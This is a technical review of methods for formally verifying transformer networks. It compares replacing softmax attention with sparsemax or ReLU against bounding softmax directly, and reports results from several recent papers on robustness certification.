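The models in *AdaSplash-2* have up to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens. The table compares them using two methods of encoding token positions, RoPE and NAPE. RoPE rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In NAPE, half of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) get no position information, and the other half lower each score in proportion to distance. Both methods are linear operations for a fixed input length, so they don't add nonlinear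 functions that would make verification harder.

| Model | Positions | Short tasks, softmax | Short tasks, entmax | Long texts, softmax | Long texts, entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | RoPE | 47.3% | 47.7% | not reported | not reported |
| 350 million | NAPE | 47.1% | 48.1% | not reported | not reported |
| 1 billion | RoPE | 52.5% | 51.2% | 27.3% | 23.4% |
| 1 billion | NAPE | 53.0% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 39.4% |

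The long-text columns give average scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, with inputs of 32,000 tokens. The paper reports that entmax matches or beats softmax on short tasks at both model sizes, but with RoPE the larger entmax model is 1.3 points worse. Someone who swaps softmax for entmax may therefore have to change the position encoding too.

*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) reports that sigmoid attention matches softmax on language, vision and speech if it is properly normalised. This might explain why, in the 2016 test, the unnormalised version did no better than no attention. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) found sigmoid attention comparable to or better than softmax on most benchmarks in a language model with 1 billion parameters. Neither result shows whether a hard-sigmoid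 would do as well.

There is less evidence for ReLU attention in language than in vision. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) trained two models to fill in missing words, identical except that one used softmax and the other used a variant of ReLU attention. The softmax model had a lower loss. The variant differs from dividing ReLU by L, so this result doesn't rule out that simpler version.

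## Can softmax attention be verified without replacing it?

Softmax attention can be verified without replacing it, at least in small networks, but usually without a guaranteed answer. The verifier keeps softmax and encloses its outputs between bounds that are easier to compute with. A proof then applies to the softmax network itself, so no one has to bound the difference between that network and a piecewise-linear replacement. If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, the verifier returns "unknown".

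### Bounding attention one operation at a time

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers. It encloses every number in the network between two linear functions of the input. For attention, it works through these steps:

1. Multiply the entries of each query and key, and add the products to get the scores.
2. Take the exponential of each score, which lies below a chord and above a tangent line.
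3. Add up the exponentials.
4. Take the reciprocal of the sum, again between a chord and a tangent, and multiply it by each exponential to get the weights.
5. Multiply the weights by the values and add up the results.

The bounds on products come from a simple observation. If q is at least q₁ and k is at least k₁, then (q − q₁)(k − k₁) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound:

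q·k ≥ k₁·q + q₁·k − q₁·k₁

The upper bound works the same way, using the largest value of k.

Each step loses some precision. The next table shows the range these rules give for the first token's weight when there are two tokens and the second token's score is fixed at 0.

| First token's score | True range | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.430 to 0.580 | 0.471 to 0.537 |
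| −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.10 to 1.99 | 0.01 to 2.69 |

The linear bounds are tight when the score varies little. For the wider range, they allow a weight of 2.69, although no weight can exceed 1. The rules divide the largest possible exponential, 2.72, by the smallest possible sum, but the two can't occur together because the sum includes that exponential. The tangent line also puts the smallest sum at 1.01 instead of 1.37.

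These losses build up with depth. Shi and colleagues trained small transformers to judge whether reviews were positive, and let the vector that represents one word move in any direction. The table shows the average distance within which they could prove that the answer stays the same and, for comparison, the distance to the nearest real word that changes the answer.

| Layers | Yelp, proved | Yelp, nearest harmful word | SST, proved | SST, nearest harmful word |
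|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The true limit lies between the proven distance and the distance at which a word substitution changes the answer, since a vector that matches no word might change it sooner. As layers are added, the proven distance shrinks but those substitutions stay about equally far away, so the shrinkage probably reflects looser bounds more than weaker networks. Interval arithmetic does far worse, proving a distance of less than a billionth for three layers on Yelp.

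Wei and colleagues later tightened the linear bounds on softmax by using planes tangent to their convex bounds. With these planes, they verified significantly more images on MNIST networks with self-attention than with the older linear bounds.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

All these methods bound softmax without considering how the network uses the weights. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, include that use in the problem. By the time a verifier reaches an attention layer, it can have an interval for each score and a coefficient cⱼ for each token. The coefficient is the least that token j's value can contribute to the margin, per unit of weight. The verifier then needs the smallest possible value of

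Σ cⱼpⱼ

where pⱼ are the softmax weights and each score can be anywhere in its interval. The intervals together form a box with one dimension per token.

The minimum always occurs at a corner of the box, where every score is at one end of its interval. To see this, write yⱼ for the exponential of score j. The sum becomes

(Σ cⱼyⱼ) / (Σ yⱼ)

Now hold every y fixed except yᵢ. The expression has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), and its slope is

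(cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)²

The sign of the slope doesn't depend on yᵢ, so the expression only rises, only falls or stays constant as yᵢ increases. We can therefore move yᵢ to one end of its interval without increasing the result. Doing this for each token in turn leads to a corner.

A box of score bounds for K tokens has 2ᴷ corners, or about 563 trillion for 49 tokens, but sorting the coefficients reduces the number to check to K + 1. If ρ is the minimum of the softmax-weighted average, a token whose coefficient is below ρ must have its score at its upper bound, because giving it more weight would lower the average. A token whose coefficient is above ρ must have its score at its lower bound, and one whose coefficient equals ρ can be at either. The scores at their upper bounds therefore belong to the tokens with the smallest coefficients, and only the number of these tokens remains to be found.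 Running totals make each candidate quick to compute, so sorting takes most of the time.

For example, suppose three tokens have scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, each of which can move by up to 0.5, and coefficients 1.8, −1 and 1. In increasing order of coefficient, the tokens are the second, third and first.

| Scores at their upper end | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| None | 0.714 |
| Second token | 0.066 |
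| Second and third | 0.170 |
| All three | 0.714 |

The first and last rows agree because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change softmax. The minimum is 0.066, so the sum is always positive.

Bounding each weight separately can't prove this, even with the tightest possible range for each one. The first weight is at least 0.292, the second at most 0.598 and the third at least 0.047, which gives

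1.8 × 0.292 − 0.598 + 0.047 ≈ −0.03

These three weights add up to only 0.94, so they can't occur together.

### How much does it help?

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built this calculation into CROWN, a standard method for passing linear bounds through a network. They tested small image classifiers that treat patches of each image as tokens. The next table shows results for MNIST classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the percentages are of the images that the network classifies correctly.

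| Task | Tokens | Change per pixel | Proved with CROWN | Proved with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large when the network only has to tell 0 from 1. With all ten digits, most images remain unproved.

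The improvement is smaller for complete blocks, where more nonlinear layers follow the attention. For these, the program computes both the CROWN bound and the new bound and keeps the better one. The percentages below are out of all test images, including those the network misclassifies.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Change per pixel | Proved with CROWN | Proved with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
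| Fashion-MNIST | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, narrower network | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 34.6% | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies almost two thirds of the unperturbed images, so its results are weak evidence about useful classifiers.

Two stronger baselines are α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the linear bounds, and the branch-and-bound search of α,β-CROWN. On artificial attention blocks with four tokens, Vertex-Softmax proved 62.5% of the cases in one setting, compared with 50.0% for both baselines. In another, it proved 50.0%, compared with 25.0% for α-CROWN and 29.2% for branch-and-bound. Each setting had only 24 cases. Vertex-Softmax took less than 0.1 seconds per case, α-CROWN less than two seconds, and branch-and-bound between 268 and 395 seconds on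 average, with a 600-second limit. On one of the image models, α-CROWN proved 41.0% of the images and Vertex-Softmax 33.7%.

The speed advantage doesn't carry over to complete blocks. On MNIST, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, about ten times as long as CROWN alone. Sorting and checking the corners took only 0.0002 seconds of that, and nearly all the rest went into computing the intervals and coefficients.

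### What "exact" covers

Vertex-Softmax is exact only for the softmax step, given the score intervals and the coefficients. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method using only this information can give a better bound. A better bound for the whole network requires information that the intervals leave out.

Intervals leave out information such as how the scores move together. Suppose there are only two tokens, and their scores are always equal, anywhere from −1 to 1. Softmax then gives each token a weight of exactly 0.5. A verifier that uses only the intervals must also consider the case where one score is −1 and the other is 1, so it has to allow weights from about 0.12 to 0.88.

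The intervals also don't capture how a token's score relates to its value. If a change to the input raises a token's score and lowers its value, the verifier may still combine the highest score with the highest value. In a small diagnostic test with a single row of attention weights, this loss accounted for about three quarters of the remaining gap. Treating the rows of attention weights separately and bounding the later layers cause further losses.

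The experiments also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while the proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic. In the Fashion-MNIST test with changes of 0.02, every proved margin was at least 0.0001, so rounding probably didn't affect those verdicts.

### The products are the hard part

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the main difficulty in verifying attention comes from multiplying queries by keys. If the scores vary freely in a box and the values are fixed, sorting finds the worst case quickly. If a query and a key vary in boxes instead, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even for one attention head with two tokens and fixed values. Fixing the query makes the exact worst case for one head easy to compute again, with a median time of 0.13 seconds on GPT-2.

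Ataei also explains why bounding one operation at a time gives such loose bounds. Each operation is assigned its own worst case, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. For example, if the squares of 768 numbers add up to at most 1, any one square can reach 1, so bounding them separately allows a total of 768. Much the same happens with the variance in GPT-2's layer normalisation, where this approach overestimates the largest change by a factor of 767.

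His alternative puts all of a head's products into one optimisation problem. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But when the query could vary, computing one bound for one head with 13 tokens took a median of 382 seconds, and the model has 144 heads.

A cheaper improvement comes from Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Their method, BuFFeT, uses the fact that every product has two natural upper planes, of which Shi and colleagues always use the same one. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the planes are simply q and k. At q = 1 and k = 0, the first gives 1 and the second gives the true product, 0. The smaller of two bounds a and b is always valid, and a ReLU can express it:

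min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The verifier can now apply the linear bounds that researchers developed for ReLU networks. ReLU(x) is never below αx for any α between 0 and 1, so the product is at most

(1 − α)·a + α·b

One version of BuFFeT chooses α by a simple rule, while the other adjusts all the α values by gradient descent until the proof succeeds. The lower planes work the same way.

Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers on 140 tasks each, or 1,400 in total. For each task, they looked for the largest change to one word's vector that each method could prove harmless. With one layer, the results were close to those of Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, the rule-based version proved changes up to 1.8 times as large harmless, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times as large. The optimised version did worse than Shi and colleagues' method on only one task, but it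 took between 33 and 97 times as long. For the six-layer SST model, it took 16 minutes per task instead of 11 seconds.

The ReLUs in BuFFeT are part of the bounds, not the network, so splitting them wouldn't make the method exact. For example, at q = k = 0.5, both upper planes give 0.5, but the product qk is 0.25.

BuFFeT and better softmax bounds reduce different losses of precision, so a verifier can use both. In a small test on a three-layer network, Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds improved the proved margin by 1.2% on average, BuFFeT by 0.5% and the combination by 1.6%.

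### Replace softmax or bound it?

Replacing softmax can allow an exact proof, but only about the altered model. Bounding softmax gives sound proofs about the original model, but it can fail to prove properties that hold. In the ten-digit MNIST test with changes of 0.02, bounding left 87% of the correctly classified images without a proof. We can't tell from this result whether the network is fragile or the bounds are loose. Given enough time, an exact verifier would either prove that each image's classification is robust or find a counterexample.

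Replacing softmax doesn't make exact verification easy, because the products in attention remain. Ataei's hardness result should also apply to sparsemax attention, since the proof only requires the output to keep rising with the score, and sparsemax's output does this when two scores are close together.

Methods that bound softmax instead of replacing it may still change other parts of the model. Shi and colleagues removed the variance from layer normalisation to get tighter bounds, and Liu and colleagues did the same. Both groups also used ReLU in the feed-forward layers. A proof about a standard pretrained transformer would have to account for the variance and usually GELU.

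Bounding the softmax is the better choice if the deployed model uses softmax attention and no one can retrain it. Retraining with sparsemax or ReLU attention makes more sense when the network is small enough for an exact solver to finish and people need a definite answer for every query.

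## Has a whole transformer been built for exact verification?

Only a very small transformer has been built for exact verification. Liao and colleagues built one with about 1,600 neurons and used a solver to measure its exact robustness when one of its ten input tokens varies. Somani made similar piecewise-linear replacements in a language model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, but his proof covers only a small circuit on 1,280 listed prompts.

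### What stays nonlinear

After ReLU replaces GELU and sparsemax replaces softmax, up to four operations in a transformer are still not piecewise-linear:

- Attention multiplies queries by keys to get the scores.
- It then multiplies the attention weights by the values.
- LayerNorm divides each token's vector by its standard deviation.
- Gated units, in models that have them, multiply two signals.

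A linear solver can multiply an unknown only by a known constant, so it can't exactly represent the product of the query q and the key k when the input affects both. As with tanh, splitting into cases never makes the product exactly linear. Along the line q = k, for example, it is the parabola q². On a box with sides of length h, the tightest flat-sided enclosure of the product is off by up to h²/4.

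The polynomial degree also grows with depth. If every token varies and the rest of the network is piecewise linear, the attention weights on one linear piece of sparsemax are quadratic in the input, and multiplying them by the values makes the output cubic. A second layer raises the degree to nine. Solvers avoid these higher degrees by introducing a new variable for each product, which makes the problem larger but keeps every constraint at most quadratic.

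LayerNorm is curved in a different way. For a vector with the two entries x and −x, and without the learned scale and shift, its first output is

x/√(x² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is an S-shaped curve, much like tanh.

Solvers for mixed-integer quadratically constrained programs accept products of unknowns. They split the ranges of continuous variables as well as the 0-or-1 choices, so their answers are exact only up to a small numerical tolerance. A fully exact answer is possible in principle, because Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. This covers sparsemax attention, and also LayerNorm, since products can express a division or a square root. It doesn't cover softmax, which uses exponentials. Replacing softmax with sparsemax therefore guarantees that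 an exact algorithm exists, although Tarski's is far too slow for real networks.

The products can be hard to handle even when an approximate answer is enough. Ataei proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can bound the largest output of every head in one class of softmax heads to within 0.5% of the output's range. In these heads, a query and a key vary within boxes, and their score can change by between 1.12 and 2.

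### The lane-departure transformer

Liao and colleagues trained their networks to warn drivers who are about to leave their lane. The data came from drone recordings of motorway traffic. Each input describes one second of driving as ten time steps, which serve as tokens. Each token has 14 features, such as speed, distance from the lane's centre and time to collision with nearby vehicles. Each network predicts whether the car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all, and when.

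The transformer has two attention heads per layer and uses sparsemax and ReLU. For verification, they also took the division out of LayerNorm, leaving

w·(v − mean) + b

for each entry v, where w and b are learned constants. For comparison, they trained plain ReLU networks of similar size, in which two more fully connected layers replace attention. The table shows how often each network predicted the right direction, and how often the one-layer versions predicted the time to within 0.1 seconds.

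| Network | LayerNorm | Direction, one layer | Direction, two layers | Time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax transformer | standard | 98.01% | 98.50% | 87.24% |
| Sparsemax transformer | no division | 98.31% | 98.52% | 88.46% |
| Sparsemax transformer | none | 98.34% | 98.54% | 90.38% |
| Softmax transformer | standard | 98.01% | 98.55% | 87.11% |
| Softmax transformer | no division | 97.95% | 98.61% | 87.56% |
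| Softmax transformer | none | 98.21% | 98.64% | 88.03% |
| Plain ReLU network | standard | 97.62% | 97.81% | 83.81% |
| Plain ReLU network | no division | 97.46% | 97.89% | 83.55% |
| Plain ReLU network | none | 97.68% | 97.92% | 84.27% |

Neither replacement noticeably hurts performance here. Sparsemax is slightly ahead of softmax with one layer and slightly behind with two, and the differences in direction accuracy are at most 0.36 points. The task is small and all the networks do well on it, so it wouldn't reveal a drop in performance that appears only on harder tasks.

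The solver searches for the misclassified input closest to a given starting point. The distance between the two is the network's exact robustness at that point. For the one-layer transformer, the optimization problem had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

Most of the binary variables probably come from sorting the scores for sparsemax. The paper's encoding uses 110 binary variables for each list of ten scores. Two heads with ten queries each produce 20 lists, for a total of 2,200 variables. The shorter encoding, with one ReLU per score, would need at most 200.

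Two heuristics made the search faster. One computes tighter bounds on the sparsemax weights. The other searches for misclassified inputs in steps of increasing distance, first up to 0.01, then between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Each step covers a smaller region than the full search, which tightens the bounds on every neuron. If time runs out, the completed steps still prove a minimum distance to any misclassified input. The table shows the solving times on five samples, searching up to a distance of 0.05.

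| Method | Mean time | Slowest sample |
|---|---|---|
| No heuristics | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| Ordinary interval bounds | 1,704 s | 3,605 s |
| Interval bounds with sparsemax bounds | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| Steps of 0.01 | 794 s | 1,557 s |
| Steps of 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| Sparsemax bounds and steps of 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |
| Sparsemax bounds and steps of 0.005 | 297 s | 1,413 s |

The best combination of heuristics is more than ten times as fast as using none. The true speed-up may be larger, because the slowest runs without heuristics stopped unfinished after about an hour. But five samples are too few to rank the methods reliably. The sparsemax bounds helped a lot with steps of 0.01 but not at all with steps of 0.005.

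### How much of the input varied?

The solver could change only the last of the ten tokens, excluding its two yes-or-no features, so 12 of the 140 input numbers varied. In the one-layer network, the other nine tokens therefore have constant queries, keys and values. Of the 100 attention scores in each head, 81 are constant, 18 are linear in the input and one is a product of unknowns. Most of the products between attention weights and values also become linear. With four numbers per query, key and value, the two heads have 88 multiplications of two unknowns, compared with 1,600 if every token could vary.

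The solving times for this network are therefore little guide to how long queries would take when the whole input can change. Liao and colleagues describe their method as an interim solution and leave larger networks to future work.

They also compared the robustness of the two kinds of network. On 60 data points, with the changes to all features adding up to at most 0.03, the transformer was more robust on 26, the plain ReLU network was more robust on 32, and they tied on two. They then trained five networks of each kind and checked each one on 20 points, with a limit of 0.01. The solver proved all 100 samples robust for the plain networks but only 69 for the transformers. On the other 31, the transformers' average robustness was 0.0041.

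The 31 failures show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but they are weaker evidence about transformers in general. Liao and colleagues don't break the failures down by network, and two fragile transformers could account for all of them. They also didn't measure the exact robustness of softmax transformers, so the result doesn't show whether sparsemax contributed to the failures.

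### Removing the smooth parts of a GPT-2-sized model

Somani trained versions of a GPT-2-sized model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. He replaced softmax with sparsemax and GELU with leaky ReLU, and later removed LayerNorm. The table shows loss on held-out web text and perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles (lower is better for both).

| Model | Loss, OpenWebText | Perplexity, WikiText-103 |
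|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.1340 | 53.0 |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 55.7 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU | 3.1969 | 57.2 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU, LayerNorm removed | 3.2056 | 52.5 |
| BandNorm in place of LayerNorm | 3.3180 | 61.9 |

All three changes together raise the loss by 2.3%. Sparsemax accounts for most of this, raising the loss by about 2%. Leaky ReLU does not raise the loss on web text, although perplexity on the Wikipedia articles rises. The combined increase may not be small, given the estimate in *Training nGPT* of what a 1% difference is worth.

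Somani designed BandNorm, a piecewise-linear normalisation that limits the total size of a vector's positive entries and of its negative entries instead of dividing by the standard deviation. It was the best replacement he found for training from scratch, but the penalty for using it was far larger than for sparsemax.

Removing LayerNorm from a trained model worked much better. Somani fine-tuned the sparsemax and leaky ReLU model for 5,000 steps. During the first 3,400, he replaced the 25 LayerNorms one by one with versions that divide by a fixed number instead of each token's standard deviation. Dividing by a constant is linear, so he could then merge each replacement into the next layer. The loss rose by only 0.0087.

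The fine-tuning used about 1.3 billion tokens that the baseline was not trained on, so the comparison may understate how much the changes hurt performance. The extra training may also explain the better result on Wikipedia. Each figure comes from a single run, and Somani is the paper's only author. He has published the code and the verification records, so others can check the proofs.

The only smooth operations left in this model are the products in attention. If every token of a 13-token prompt can vary, its 144 heads compute about 1.7 million products of two unknowns. Somani reports that direct encodings of circuits from this model remained intractable.

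### Replacing attention heads with fixed programs

Somani avoided the products by replacing selected attention heads with short programs. Each program sets the attention weights by a fixed rule about the tokens' identities and positions, such as "put all the weight on the most recent quotation mark". The head therefore has no queries or keys to multiply. Its weights are constant for any given prompt, so its output is linear in the values.

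The task was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark when closing a quotation. Somani first looked for a small circuit in the model that already did this without error. A circuit with 17 connections, or edges, made one mistake on 512 new prompts. For the equivalent task with square and curly brackets, the only circuit that made no mistakes on the new prompts had 340 edges and used all 144 attention heads.

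He then built a circuit himself by choosing two heads, replacing them with programs and training the whole model further. The model again gave the right answers, but it still did so when he removed both program heads, so the programs weren't responsible for the behaviour. Much of this redundancy existed before he installed the programs, since removing the two original heads had left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct.

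Somani therefore froze everything except the program heads' value and output weights. Removing the program heads now removes everything the new training added, so the training can't create another route around them. The final circuit needs only one program head and has three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, from that layer to the program head, and from the program head to the output.

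He proved four properties of this circuit on the 1,280 prompts:

- It chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Its choice doesn't depend on irrelevant parts of the prompt.
- Every edge matters, because removing any one of them changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- Its choice stays the same if every entry of the final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

The proofs took 67 seconds in total, and the solver did no measurable search. Once the prompt is fixed, exact arithmetic determines which piece each leaky ReLU is on, and the circuit reduces to one score for each quotation mark. Checking the circuit's choices therefore amounts to running it on every prompt in exact arithmetic.

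Only the last property covers infinitely many cases, and a short calculation settles it. The output layer is linear, so the choice is safe if

margin > 0.01 × Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights that lead to the chosen and the other quotation mark. If the margin is 0.3 and the sum is 15, for example, the choice survives changes of anything less than 0.02. The smallest such limit on the 1,280 prompts was 0.015. These changes come after all the attention and feed-forward layers, so this is much weaker than robustness to changes in the input.

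The proofs don't extend to the whole model, in which other routes also affect the answer. The full model was only tested, and it chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. The properties also compare only the two quotation marks, so even if one is proved, another token could score higher than both. Somani used the same prompts to select the program, train its weights and verify the circuit. The solver found a counterexample on one short artificial input outside this set.

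Solvers can handle ordinary sparsemax attention in much smaller circuits. Somani also trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters on versions of the quotation and bracket tasks with 128 inputs each. He proved the same four kinds of property for circuits with three and six edges that still multiplied queries by keys. That model used BandNorm, and when he retrained it, the solver could no longer complete the robustness proof for half of the inputs in each task. A version without normalisation passed. For one circuit with five edges, removing BandNorm also cut the solver's problem from about 113,000 logical statements per edge to 66,000. A different circuit with program heads needed about 31,000 per edge.

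### Other attempts at exact answers

Little other work aims at exact verification of whole transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have addressed transformer verification in general only "sparingly so far". In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues still cite the method of Liao and colleagues as their example of exact verification.

Larger experiments usually keep softmax and lose the guarantee of a definite answer. For example, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) applied branch-and-bound to a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters and 3,072 input values.

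An exact answer is possible for a single softmax head if each token comes from a list, such as a word and its synonyms. Ataei's method asks whether the head's output can reach some number λ. Write sⱼ for token j's score and hⱼ for its value in the direction of interest. The output is at least λ exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

With a fixed query, each token contributes its own term to this sum, so the program can pick the best candidate for each token separately. If even the best choices give a negative sum, no combination reaches λ. Repeating this for different values of λ and every candidate query gives the worst case to any desired accuracy. With 13 tokens and five candidates each, there are 1.2 billion possible inputs, but the program needs only about 300 scores.

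This doesn't extend directly to a whole transformer. After one layer, each token's vector also depends on the choices made for other tokens, so the program can no longer pick candidates separately.

Proofs that cover inputs of every length face a more basic limit. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether an algorithm can decide if some input makes a transformer encoder give a particular answer. No algorithm can do this in every case for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. With fixed-width arithmetic, as on real computers, the problem becomes decidable, but solving it can still take exponential time or worse. It is also decidable when the input length is fixed and the vocabulary is finite, since there are then only finitely many inputs to try.

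In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs instead of networks. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small counting-based language that theorists designed to describe what transformers can compute. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by counting the opening and closing ones at each position. Their tool translates the program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and an existing model checker then tries to prove a property for inputs of every length. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark.

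The tool learns its programs from example strings, not from the weights of a trained transformer, so its proofs apply only to those programs. The method also can't guarantee an answer, because no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one input.
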